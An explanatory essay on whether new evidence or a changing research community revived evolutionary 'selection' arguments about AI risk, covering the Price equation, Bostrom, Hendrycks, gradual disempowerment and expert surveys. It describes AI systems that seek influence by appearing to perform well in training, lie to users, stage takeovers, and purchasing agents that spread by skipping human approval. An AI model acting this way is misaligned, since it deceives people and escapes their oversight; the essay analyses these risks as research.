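# Did New Evidence or a Changing Community Revive Selection Arguments About AI Risk?

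## What are selection arguments, and which ones returned after 2022?

A selection argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument that differences in how fast AI systems or institutions spread will determine which traits prevail, regardless of what their designers intended, and that the result will harm humanity. The reasoning comes from evolutionary biology. If firms buy, copy and imitate some AI systems more than others, their traits become common, whether or not anyone wanted them to. If firms and states that hand decisions to AI outgrow those that keep people in charge, handing over decisions becomes normal, even if most of the people involved would have preferred otherwise.

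Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI have known of selection arguments since the early 2000s. Until 2022, though, most of them worried more about the takeover scenario, a catastrophe in which one or more misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from what their makers wanted) seize control from humans, usually abruptly. Selection arguments have since gained attention and standing. Standing here means how seriously a community takes an argument, as shown by who discusses it, publishes it and funds work on it. To judge whether new evidence or a changing community caused this revival, we need to know which parts of a selection argument evidence could support or weaken.

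### The Lewontin conditions

Evolution by natural selection needs neither genes nor living things. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles, and biologists and philosophers have used versions of them ever since to decide whether evolutionary reasoning applies outside biology. In their usual modern form the Lewontin conditions are:

- **Variation.** Members of a population differ in some trait.
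- **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members.
- **Differences in rate of spread.** Members with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of offspring.

Lewontin's first wording was stricter because it required fitness itself, meaning success at surviving and reproducing, to pass from parent to offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) shows in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* why this requirement is too strict. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on.

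Several of Godfrey-Smith's clarifications of the Lewontin conditions matter a good deal when the population consists of software or companies. Inheritance requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the previous generation. Variation need not be random, and the conditions do not distinguish between natural and artificial selection. So a model that engineers train from scratch, reusing a predecessor's design and data, can count as its descendant, and a deliberate improvement can count as variation. It is therefore fairly easy to show that AI systems meet the conditions, but this shows less than one might hope, because the conditions hold just as fully when a breeder picks every parent.

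They also do not quite guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth. Richer parents have more children, and their children are richer than other people's children, but children also tend to end up somewhat poorer than their own parents. In a made-up population of twelve, with wealth strongly heritable, this downward drift exactly cancels the advantage of the rich, and the next generation looks just like the last. Such an exact cancellation would be unusual among animals, but AI developers and regulators are trying to achieve something close to it by correcting each new generation of systems against whatever the market rewards.

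### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory late in life, published an equation in 1970 that keeps those two influences apart. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that the biologist Andy Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, uses, it reads:

**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)**

- **z** is the value of the trait in one member of the population, written as a number.
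- **z̄** is the average of z over the whole population, and **Δz̄** is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- **w** is a member's relative fitness: the share of the next generation that descends from it, divided by its own share of the present one. Across the population w averages 1.
- **Δz**, without the bar, is the difference between the average trait value of a member's offspring and the member's own value.
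- **E** is an average over all members, each weighted by its share of the population.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when members with a high z spread faster.

Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term.

An invented example illustrates both. Suppose firms run 1,000 AI purchasing agents, of which 750 ask a person to approve each order and 250 order without asking. Let z be 0 for an agent that asks and 1 for an agent that doesn't, so that z̄ is the share of agents that order without asking, currently 0.25. Agents that don't ask are faster, and over a year firms replace each of them with three copies and each agent that asks with one.

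| Kind of agent | Number now | Share now | Copies each leaves | Number next year | Share next year | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for approval (z = 0) | 750 | 0.75 | 1 | 750 | 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 2/3 |
| Orders alone (z = 1) | 250 | 0.25 | 3 | 750 | 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ 0.25 = 2 |

The average of w times z is 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, because agents with z = 0 add nothing. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.25, leaves a covariance of 0.25. The copies are exact, so Δz is zero for every agent, and so is the transmission term. The share of agents that order without approval rises by 0.25, from 25% to 50%. At the same rates, it would reach 75% a year later and 90% the year after that. Each firm picked the faster tool, and nobody in the story decided that most purchasing should happen without approval.

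Suppose a regulator makes developers restore the approval step in half of the new copies of the agents that order alone. The copies then average 0.5, while their parents had a value of 1, so Δz for these agents is −0.5. The transmission term becomes 0.25 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.25, and the two terms sum to zero. Of the 1,500 agents now running, 375 order alone, still a quarter. If the regulator required the change in only a quarter of the new copies, the share would still rise to 37.5%.

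People can also change the selection term itself. If buyers refuse agents that place orders on their own, those agents leave fewer copies than others and the covariance turns negative. This is domestication, in which humans choose which AI systems to copy based on the traits they want, as breeders do with dogs.

The Price equation cannot forecast. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population. Critics have compared it to the footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game does need to hear this. The equation therefore supports no selection argument until someone supplies real-world values for the fitnesses and the strength of the correction. It also covers only a single step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*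 entry, one turn of Darwin's cycle can explain adaptation only if the process repeats. The 90% in the example depends entirely on the assumption that firms keep tripling the same kind of agent.

### Three claims in one argument

A complete selection argument about AI combines three claims, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. Selection operates on AI systems, or on the institutions that use them.
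2. Selection outweighs what designers and regulators intend.
3. Selection favours traits that are bad for humans.

The easiest of these claims to defend is that selection operates at all. AI products differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. These are the Lewontin conditions for natural selection, and web browsers meet them in much the same way. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a lecture that shares its title with his 2023 paper, Dan Hendrycks says that selection varies in intensity, depending on how much competition and variation there is. That seems right, so evidence of how strongly a particular trait affects the spread of AI systems would be much more informative than the unsurprising observation that they meet the Lewontin conditions.

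Whether selection outweighs intentions depends on the relative strength of the two. In the purchasing example, the outcome depended on whether the regulator reached half of the new copies or a quarter. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Maarten Boudry has objected that today's systems are domesticated and that the paper overstates how near the dangerous regime is. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

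The claim about harm needs separate support, because selection can just as well favour accuracy or honesty where buyers can check for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) makes a careful pessimistic case. Humour, love, art and play make up much of what people value in life, and the dispositions behind them were adaptive in the human past. Nothing guarantees that they will stay adaptive when minds can run as software and copy themselves at will. Agents that drop such things and work without pause might then outcompete the agents that keep them, whom Bostrom calls eudaemonic. Animals and people both use extravagance to advertise their quality, but Bostrom doubts that this would preserve play and art, partly because a future agent could have an auditor inspect and certify its abilities using far fewer resources.

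Bostrom concluded from this only that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will keep leading to good outcomes. Hendrycks goes further, arguing that selection will favour selfish AI agents, where "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads the agent at others' expense, whatever its motive. Evidence strong enough to support Bostrom's conclusion may do little to support Hendrycks's, because expecting a bad outcome is a much stronger claim than saying a good one isn't assured.

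"Bad for humans" can also mean different things. Bostrom says the losers of a competition may run out of resources and die out, or they may live on, perhaps in numbers as large as before, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero. He counts both as disasters. The second is milder, but the losers still miss out on everything they could have done with the resources. Someone who cares mainly that people now alive stay safe and comfortable could accept the whole argument and be much less troubled by it.

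### Selection among AI systems, and among firms and states

In the purchasing example, selection acts on AI agents, which vary and which firms copy. Selection can also act on companies, which vary in the proportion of decisions they leave to AI. If companies that delegate more grow faster, average delegation rises. States competing for wealth or military power could come to delegate more in the same way.

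The two levels call for different remedies. Making every AI agent perfectly obedient to its owner would remove any danger from agents with selfish traits of their own, but it would not help a company that loses business because its managers insist on reading contracts before signing them and a rival's managers do not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, focuses mostly on this second level. It describes how people could lose influence, without any seizure of power, as AI replaces human work and judgement in the economy, culture and the state. It concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent this. Selection is only part of the paper's case, which also rests on the claim that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's labour.

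Bostrom had already explained why a local remedy might fail. A country could tax or ban the agents it feared and protect the ways of life it valued, but if that policy made it less productive, less scrupulous rivals would outgrow it, and selection would return at the level of countries. Bostrom's answer was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This might be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so selection could not act at a higher level. Bostrom added that a power that expected rivals to overtake it might give up its protective policy in advance. Foresight can therefore produce much the same result as selection without any firm going bankrupt or any state collapsing, which makes the two hard to tell apart from outside.

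### How this differs from a takeover

In a takeover scenario, the decisive failure happens inside one AI system or a group of them. Training gives an AI goals its makers did not want, and the AI becomes capable enough to act on them and take control. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most work on existential risk from AI has focused on this scenario or on deliberate misuse. They present gradual disempowerment as an alternative that requires neither a sudden jump in capabilities nor a coordinated bid for power.

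In the lecture, Hendrycks compares the two outlooks. On the view centred on training, one dominant AI fanatically pursues a flawed objective, any misalignment is fatal, and the task is to find an airtight solution before the system wipes everyone out. On the evolutionary view, there are many agents, some misalignment is inevitable, and the task is to keep competition from leading humans and AI systems into a bad equilibrium. A careful laboratory that solves its own alignment problem has done most of what the first view requires, but on the second view its product may still lose to competitors.

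The two columns overlap more than they appear to. Selection might produce the deceptive, power-seeking system that later stages a takeover, in which case it explains where the dangerous AI came from but the outcome is the same. Catching an AI system in a lie therefore does not by itself favour a selection argument over its older rival, since we would expect deception under both. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the deceptive systems spread because they deceive.

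### Old statements and new ones

Both ideas appear in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a catalogue of dangers. It lists a takeover by a badly programmed superintelligence among the "shrieks", futures that realise only a sliver of what was possible. The erosion of human potential or core values by evolutionary development is among the "whimpers", which play out slowly. Bostrom's 2004 essay developed the whimper at length. Wilson's mailing-list post *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) quotes an announcement in which Bostrom mentions having had the essay half-written since 2001. Other statements followed from the blogger Scott Alexander in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), and Andrew Critch and David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020).

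The revival began in 2023 with Hendrycks's paper and a taxonomy of societal-scale risks by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Gradual Disempowerment*, with Krueger among its authors, followed in January 2025. The argument reached PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in April 2026 with the paper on evolvable AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* presented that paper as a warning from evolutionary biology. By July the journal was carrying a dispute over it, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) were citing Hendrycks as an ally in *Reply to Boudry*.

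Critch and Krueger appear on both lists, so people who had held such views for years helped write the later papers. The theory is even older. Lewontin and Price both published in 1970, and by 2004 Bostrom had applied evolutionary reasoning to digital minds, competing powers and the need for global coordination. This reasoning was available long before ChatGPT, but relatively few people thinking about AI risk gave it much weight, which raises the question of what changed after 2022.

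## Did researchers come to believe these arguments, or only discuss them more?

We need to know whether researchers changed their minds before we ask why. They can discuss an argument more (attention), take it more seriously (standing), or think it more likely to be true (credence). These often change independently. An argument can get plenty of attention because many people want to rebut it, and a conference can publish a paper whose conclusion most of its reviewers doubt.

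At least one prominent reader treated Hendrycks's paper with respect but was not persuaded by it. Hendrycks posted the paper on 28 March 2023 and had revised it three times by mid-July. In April the economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed it in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). The blogger described Hendrycks as a serious person, well known in the area, but admitted to not understanding why Hendrycks found the paper so forceful. The blogger noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, while Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments.

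### Publications, citations and courses

*Gradual Disempowerment* shows the clearest gain in standing. It appeared in January 2025, and in July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field, published a version in its proceedings. In that version, *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for a view and report no experiments, as the title indicates. Its acceptance suggests that reviewers thought the argument worth putting before their colleagues, but is weak evidence about how many of them expect humanity to lose its influence in this way.

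There is little citation data. In April 2026, about fifteen months after the paper's release, the third-party reference site Longterm Wiki listed 49 citations for it, without giving a source for the figure. A single count cannot show a trend, and some citations come from critics. For example, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats four accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', as a new class of scenario, then criticises two of them.

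The idea has also entered teaching. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, offers beginners a short version of the paper, *Gradual disempowerment summary*. It opens in an imagined 2040 where people have money, entertainment and charming AI companions, but no power to do anything in the world. In *I started with a workplace question*, one participant in a BlueDot course recalls that gradual disempowerment stood out from everything else in the course and prompted a second look at findings from their own workplace. Course content affects an idea's standing because it determines what many newcomers read first.

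Together with the 2026 paper in PNAS, this is enough to establish that attention and standing rose. Credence is much harder to establish.

### What researchers believed in 2020

To show that credence rose, we would need a measurement from before 2022. The best available one comes from August 2020, when Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, meaning that humanity had died out or permanently lost most of its potential, and to divide their probability among five scenarios and a sixth option for anything else.

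| Scenario | What goes wrong | Part played by selection |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | None |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence | Possible, but not required |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they later fail catastrophically | Selection during training |
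| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic | None in the description |
| Misuse | Someone uses AI deliberately to cause the catastrophe | None |
| Other | Anything else | Unknown |

The five named scenarios were nearly tied, so neither part of "What failure looks like" stood out from the rest. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". (Medians, unlike means, need not add up to 100%.) The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

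Individual respondents, however, rated the scenarios very differently. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. They were also unsure of their answers. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about the odds of a fair die.

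The two scenarios taken from Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* come nearest to a selection argument, but they are only rough proxies. Part 1 has an ending that fits a selection argument, in which people lose influence without necessarily facing a coup. But it happens because developers can train an AI to improve a number more easily than to serve the purpose behind the number. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about the survey, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, gives the example of a robot policeman that lowers the crime rate by making crimes harder to report. Such behavior could arise with one AI system and no competitors.

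Part 2 does involve selection. Training keeps whatever appears to do the task well, and an AI that wants influence has good reason to appear to do so. But this selection happens inside a developer's training process rather than among competing products or firms, and the story ends much like a takeover scenario. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett grouped both parts with "Superintelligence" as concerns about misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave the three together 50%.

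No answer clearly covered the fear that cautious companies would lose out to companies that delegate everything. Someone with that fear could have chosen part 1 or "other", and most of the scenarios described under "other" had never been written up publicly. The baseline for selection arguments therefore depends on which of these answers one counts.

Another difficulty is that the probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median respondent put the overall chance of one at about 10%. A person who accepted that estimate and gave part 1 a tenth of the total would have thought part 1 only about 1% likely.

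A scenario's conditional share can also rise without anyone becoming more worried about it. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, made up of 16 points for takeover, 2 for a gradual loss of influence and 2 for everything else. The gradual scenario's share is then one tenth. If the researcher later cuts takeover to 6 points, the total falls to 10% and the gradual scenario's share doubles to one fifth, even though its probability is still 2%.

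Opinion was already changing in 2020, when 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that respondents might only have come to expect some other catastrophe first. Respondents were also recalling their earlier views, which is less reliable than recording them at the time. Still, well before ChatGPT, many researchers had begun to move away from the scenario of a single AI taking over, so events after 2022 cannot explain all of that shift.

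### What safety researchers expected in 2023 and early 2024

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024, at the beginning of the revival. The interviewer asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, what the most likely route would be. Seven respondents accepted to some degree the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it.

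Three others, or five on a more generous count, described something structural, where the harm comes from changes in the economy or in institutions:

- Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that hardly needs human input. At some point it stops making sense for humans to be in charge, and they end up in something like a wildlife preserve.
- Nora Belrose worried most about extreme inequality. Most people can now contribute something through their labour, which limits how poor they can become, and AI might remove that floor. Belrose put the chance of such inequality becoming locked in at around 5%, against 1% for a takeover.
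- Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust on which banking, law and much else depend.
- Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the usual takeover story, expected a complicated mixture of job losses, shifts in wealth and a gradual loss of human control.
- David Krueger blamed humanity's inability to coordinate, but thought the eventual result would be an out-of-control replicator much like the superintelligence of the older accounts.

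The last two fit only partly, because Turner's account is more a list of trends than a scenario and Krueger's ends close to a takeover.

Few of these accounts are selection arguments. Filan's and Belrose's resemble gradual disempowerment, but neither depends on the claim that competition favours the systems or institutions responsible. Hadfield's is more about trust than rates of spread. Krueger's comes closest, because it starts with failed coordination and ends with something that replicates, but Krueger was already persuaded by such arguments.

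Comparing three or five out of 17 with the percentages from 2020 would not reliably show a trend. The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which tends to bring in dissenters. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took part, and its members are among the most convinced that takeover is likely. Not every topic came up in every interview, so a respondent who never mentioned structural risks may still have believed in them. The interviews do show that some people in the field held structural views before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, since the last interview took place eleven months earlier.

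### Two people who gave numbers

Andrew Critch has published one of the highest estimates of the chance that AI gradually leads to human extinction. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and dies out as a result. Critch gives a further 50% chance that humanity survives that stage but gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and dies out later. Critch told a reader that the two estimates do not overlap, so they total 85%. Critch places most of the 50% in the 2030s, when the process would become irreversible, and expects the last humans to die in the 2040s.

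The gradual route accounts for 50 of Critch's 85 points, or about 59%. If Critch had answered the 2020 question in these terms, that share would have been roughly five times the median for any named scenario.

Selection is part of the mechanism. Critch expects industries that serve machines, such as mining, freight and manufacturing, to outgrow those that serve people, and he expects a minority who accept this to gain power as it happens. The mechanism also depends a good deal on that minority's willingness to see humanity replaced, so the estimate only partly reflects belief in selection.

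Critch reports concluding around 2015 or 2016 that risks from many interacting AI systems were even more neglected than risks from a single one, so the post does not show a recent change of mind either. In 2024, Critch was still complaining that effective altruists, members of a movement that supports much AI safety work, did not take the gradual scenario seriously enough. One reader of the post agreed that a slow decline might carry as much risk as an early loss of control, but gave lower probabilities than Critch did. Another thought that if a technology could cause extinction within a decade, the gradual process would add little to the risk.

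*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a list that puts Hendrycks's probability of doom at 20% in 2021 and 80% in 2023, the year of the natural selection paper. The increase is large and falls in the right period, but it is only one person's estimate. It also covers every way AI might end in disaster, so rapid progress in AI could have raised it without making him more confident in evolutionary reasoning.

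### Surveys since 2025

Several recent surveys asked about related topics but not about selection itself. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, of whom only 9% were safety researchers, how far they agreed with nine statements. The statements covered topics such as whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI and whether advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, but none concerned selection or gradual disempowerment. Field took them from objections raised in interviews that another researcher began in March 2022, so although the survey was published after the revival had begun, it measured reactions to arguments that were current before the revival.

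For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers between rounds. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts who rated this risk gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 7% chance with practical, affordable countermeasures.

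This is weaker support for selection arguments than it first appears. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, and they counted anything that caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Someone could expect a rushed release to do that much damage without believing that competition will steadily favour harmful traits.

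Their list also included multi-agent risks and "loss of human agency", which covers people handing key decisions to AI and is the closest match for gradual disempowerment. Neither was among the five risks rated most severe or the five that experts most often named as a top concern. The ranking may slightly understate slow-moving risks, since the questions looked only five years ahead. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may picture security disasters more easily than gradual social change.

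*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) is a smaller survey of 59 people who work on existential risk for a living and attended a summit on the subject in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The question combined a violent takeover with a slow loss of influence, so we cannot tell from the answers which outcome people had in mind.

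On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The cause they most wanted to expand was preventing people from using AI to seize power, with 43 of the 59 in favour. Doubts about misaligned takeover can therefore increase support for work on human power grabs rather than for selection arguments.

Kulveit objected in the comments that the organisers had invited people from one cluster of opinion, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed several groups outside that cluster. One of them, "multi-agent/sociopolitical safety", included both the commenter and Kulveit, though the commenter conceded that it was not yet very well defined. So by early 2026, people sympathetic to these arguments could describe themselves as a camp within the field, but not its mainstream.

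One series of surveys, run by the research group AI Impacts, does repeat its questions to large numbers of AI researchers over time. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the group's third poll since 2016, in which half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Repeated polls can track how worried researchers are, but this question, too, covers only the outcome and not how it would happen.

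No known survey has asked comparable groups of researchers about selection or gradual disempowerment at two times, so a rise in their average credence is unproven. It may well have happened, but the available figures would look much the same if a fairly constant minority had become more visible. A better test would repeat the 2020 question with a separate scenario for competition, ask for each scenario's overall probability as well as its share, and record who had answered the first time. Without that record, even a clear rise in the average could come entirely from new people joining the field.

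## How can the effect of evidence be told from the effect of a changing community?

After 2022, AI systems became far more capable and far more widely used, while the AI safety community grew and took in people from other disciplines. Because these changes happened together, either could plausibly have caused the revival. To separate their effects, we need a measure of how much an observation should change someone's mind and a way to find out whether it did.

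### How far an observation should move a credence

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how credences ought to change. Its rule for new evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry, is to drop the possibilities the evidence rules out and scale up your credences in the rest until they add up to 1 again. The scaling preserves the ratios between those credences.

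Suppose a reader thinks a selection argument has a 20% chance of being true, then learns of an event that had a 60% chance of happening if the argument is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the argument is true in 200 and false in 800. The event happens in 120 of the 200 and 240 of the 800. The argument is therefore true in 120 of the 360 remaining possibilities, so the reader's credence should rise to 33%.

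The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 60 ÷ 30 = 2. A credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 1 to 2, or 33%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would bring the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second news story about the same observation would barely change the odds, because newspapers would have covered it whether or not the claim was true.

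A reader who started at 2% would end up just below 4% after the first observation, and would have reasoned just as well as the reader who went from 20% to 33%. Bayesians disagree about how far rationality constrains the starting point. Some allow any internally consistent credences, while others also require them to be unbiased. Lasting disagreement about selection arguments therefore doesn't show that either side has ignored the evidence.

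An observation supports a claim most strongly when it would be very surprising if the claim were false. General relativity implied that the Sun would bend starlight, and physicists were surprised when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed this during the eclipse of 1919. Selection arguments rarely make such specific predictions. They imply that certain traits will tend to spread, which could also happen for other reasons, so most likelihood ratios are probably modest.

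### Four tests

A likelihood ratio measures how far people should have moved. Four tests help to establish what actually moved them:

- **Timing:** whether the evidence came before the change in view.
- **Citation:** whether the people making the argument relied on the evidence.
- **Conversion:** whether long-standing members of the community changed their minds, or newcomers brought the view with them.
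- **Specificity:** whether the evidence favours selection arguments over rival accounts of AI risk.

Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can confirm one. An experiment from 2024 can't have led Hendrycks to post a paper in March 2023, but it could have persuaded people who read the paper later, so authors and readers need separate timelines. Publication dates can also mislead, since Bostrom had half-written the 2004 essay by 2001. Timing won't rule out most candidate causes of the revival, because new evidence and new people both arrived in the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

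To pass the citation test, a paper must cite evidence without which its conclusion would be less well supported. The test can miss real influences, because a researcher might change their mind after a week of using a chatbot and never mention it in print. Readers may also accept an argument for different reasons than its author did. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, described how newer arguments, including the argument that competition might erode human values, had become prominent alongside the original case for worrying about AI. Adamczewski found that it was not always clear which of these arguments motivated people in the field.

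### When the average rises but few people change their minds

Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted at least six distinct reasons people gave for working on AI safety. In the discussion that followed, Ngo suggested three ways a field's arguments might shift. Newcomers might join because of the old arguments, then disagree with them and develop new ones. The original proponents might change their minds. Or they might have held the "new" views all along but underemphasized them. Ngo expected no single explanation to cover every shift.

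One commenter who had been involved from the early days argued for the last of these. The commenter recalled that early interest in a singleton came partly from a fear that a competitive world with many powers might end badly whatever anyone did. The older outlook therefore already included something close to a selection argument, even if the best-known writings gave more space to a single AI with a badly chosen goal.

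An invented example shows how much newcomers can affect a community's average credence. A community of 400 people has an average credence of 20% in selection arguments. Over three years, 50 people leave, and the average among the 350 who stay rises from 20% to 22%. Another 750 people join, with an average of 34%. The new average is (350 × 22% + 750 × 34%) ÷ 1,100, or about 30.2%.

A survey would show average belief rising from 20% to 30%. People changing their minds accounts for only 0.6 points of the 10.2-point rise, because 350 people each moved by two points and the average is taken over 1,100 people. The newcomers account for the rest. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average belief caused by people joining or leaving.

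Even the 0.6 points depend on who left. The example assumed that the 50 leavers had the same average as everyone else. If they were instead sceptics with an average of 6%, the other 350 must have averaged 22% from the start, and the result can be explained without anyone changing their mind. Because sceptics leaving and people being persuaded can produce identical averages, a proper test of whether people changed their minds needs each person's answer at both dates.

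The community can also change because more people are counted as members, even if nobody's views change. One reader of Adamczewski's post noted that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger of AI was its use by bad people. The reader suggested that such people may now be included in the community more than before, rather than having "popped into existence" since. Similarly, some of the 750 newcomers might be economists or biologists who have worried about competition for decades and count as members only because the field now recognises their work as AI safety.

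A large composition effect still doesn't show that evidence was unimportant. Here are three histories for the 750 newcomers:

- They had an average credence of 10%, learned of a striking experiment, rose to 34% and changed careers as a result. Evidence did nearly all the work, but it did so before they joined, when no survey of the community would have included them.
- They had believed it at 34% for years because their training made competition an obvious thing to worry about. New evidence did nothing to their credence, though it may have drawn their attention to AI.
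- They had no opinion until they took an introductory course, and they adopted the view of the people who taught it.

All three produce the same 30% average. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the newcomers what they believed before they joined and why they came. Even then, the answers would leave out people who looked at the argument, found it weak and went to work on something else. Because those people are missing, the average among those who join will usually exaggerate how persuasive an argument is.

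The views of long-standing members are also hard to interpret. Some already believed the argument, as Critch did by about 2016, so they could not move much further towards it. Others may change their views because their colleagues have. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, examines a related shift among people who give great weight to the far future. Many of them used to focus on preventing human extinction and now worry more about a few people gaining extreme power.

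Hutchinson found several changes in the world that would support this shift. Alignment looks more promising than some had expected, AI progress has been continuous and fairly fast, and the US government is in worse shape than people had hoped. But Hutchinson also listed causes that could have changed opinions without justifying the change. Turmoil on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power vivid. The coalition working on AI had also grown to include many people who find dangerous concentrations of power more plausible than extinction, which gives everyone a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasise the shared concern. Hutchinson moved somewhat towards the newer view, which a survey would record as a change of mind, but was nervous that this was partly deference to the "general zeitgeist".

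Priorities can also change without any change in belief. In reply to Hutchinson, the philosopher William MacAskill guessed that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities as the problem of concentrated human power did. On that view, part of the shift corrected a lopsided allocation. Someone might likewise take up selection arguments because hardly anyone else was working on them, without thinking them any more likely to be true.

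### Evidence that supports several stories at once

The likelihood ratio for a selection argument depends on which alternative the argument is compared with. Suppose a reader considers three possibilities: selection leads to a bad outcome, a takeover leads to one, or neither does. These can overlap, but treating them as mutually exclusive keeps the arithmetic simple. The table gives invented figures for two possible observations, each considered separately.

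| | Selection | Takeover | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence at the start | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that an AI system lies to its users in a test | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Credence after seeing the lie | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that customers keep choosing the AI products that lie most | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Credence after seeing what customers choose | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The lie raises the reader's credence in selection from 20% to 25%, so it is evidence for selection. But it also raises credence in takeover from 40% to 50%, so takeover remains twice as probable as selection. Observations like this could explain why people came to worry more about AI in general, but not why they turned to selection arguments in particular. The customers' choices are twice as probable under selection as under either rival, so they make selection as probable as takeover.

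Of the four tests, only specificity concerns how good a reason the evidence provides. The others concern whose views changed, when, and on what stated grounds. A community could pass those three because its members saw an AI system lie, cited the case and sincerely changed their minds about selection. They would still have made a mistake if they had lowered their credence in takeover because of that case.

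### Changing your mind without new observations

Besides new observations and social change, a better understanding of an argument can rightly change someone's mind. Philosophers of science encountered this possibility in the problem of old evidence. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the excess, and physicists have counted this in the theory's favour ever since. But the simple rule seems to give this evidence no weight. Physicists were already certain about the orbit, so its probability was 1 whether or not the theory was true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

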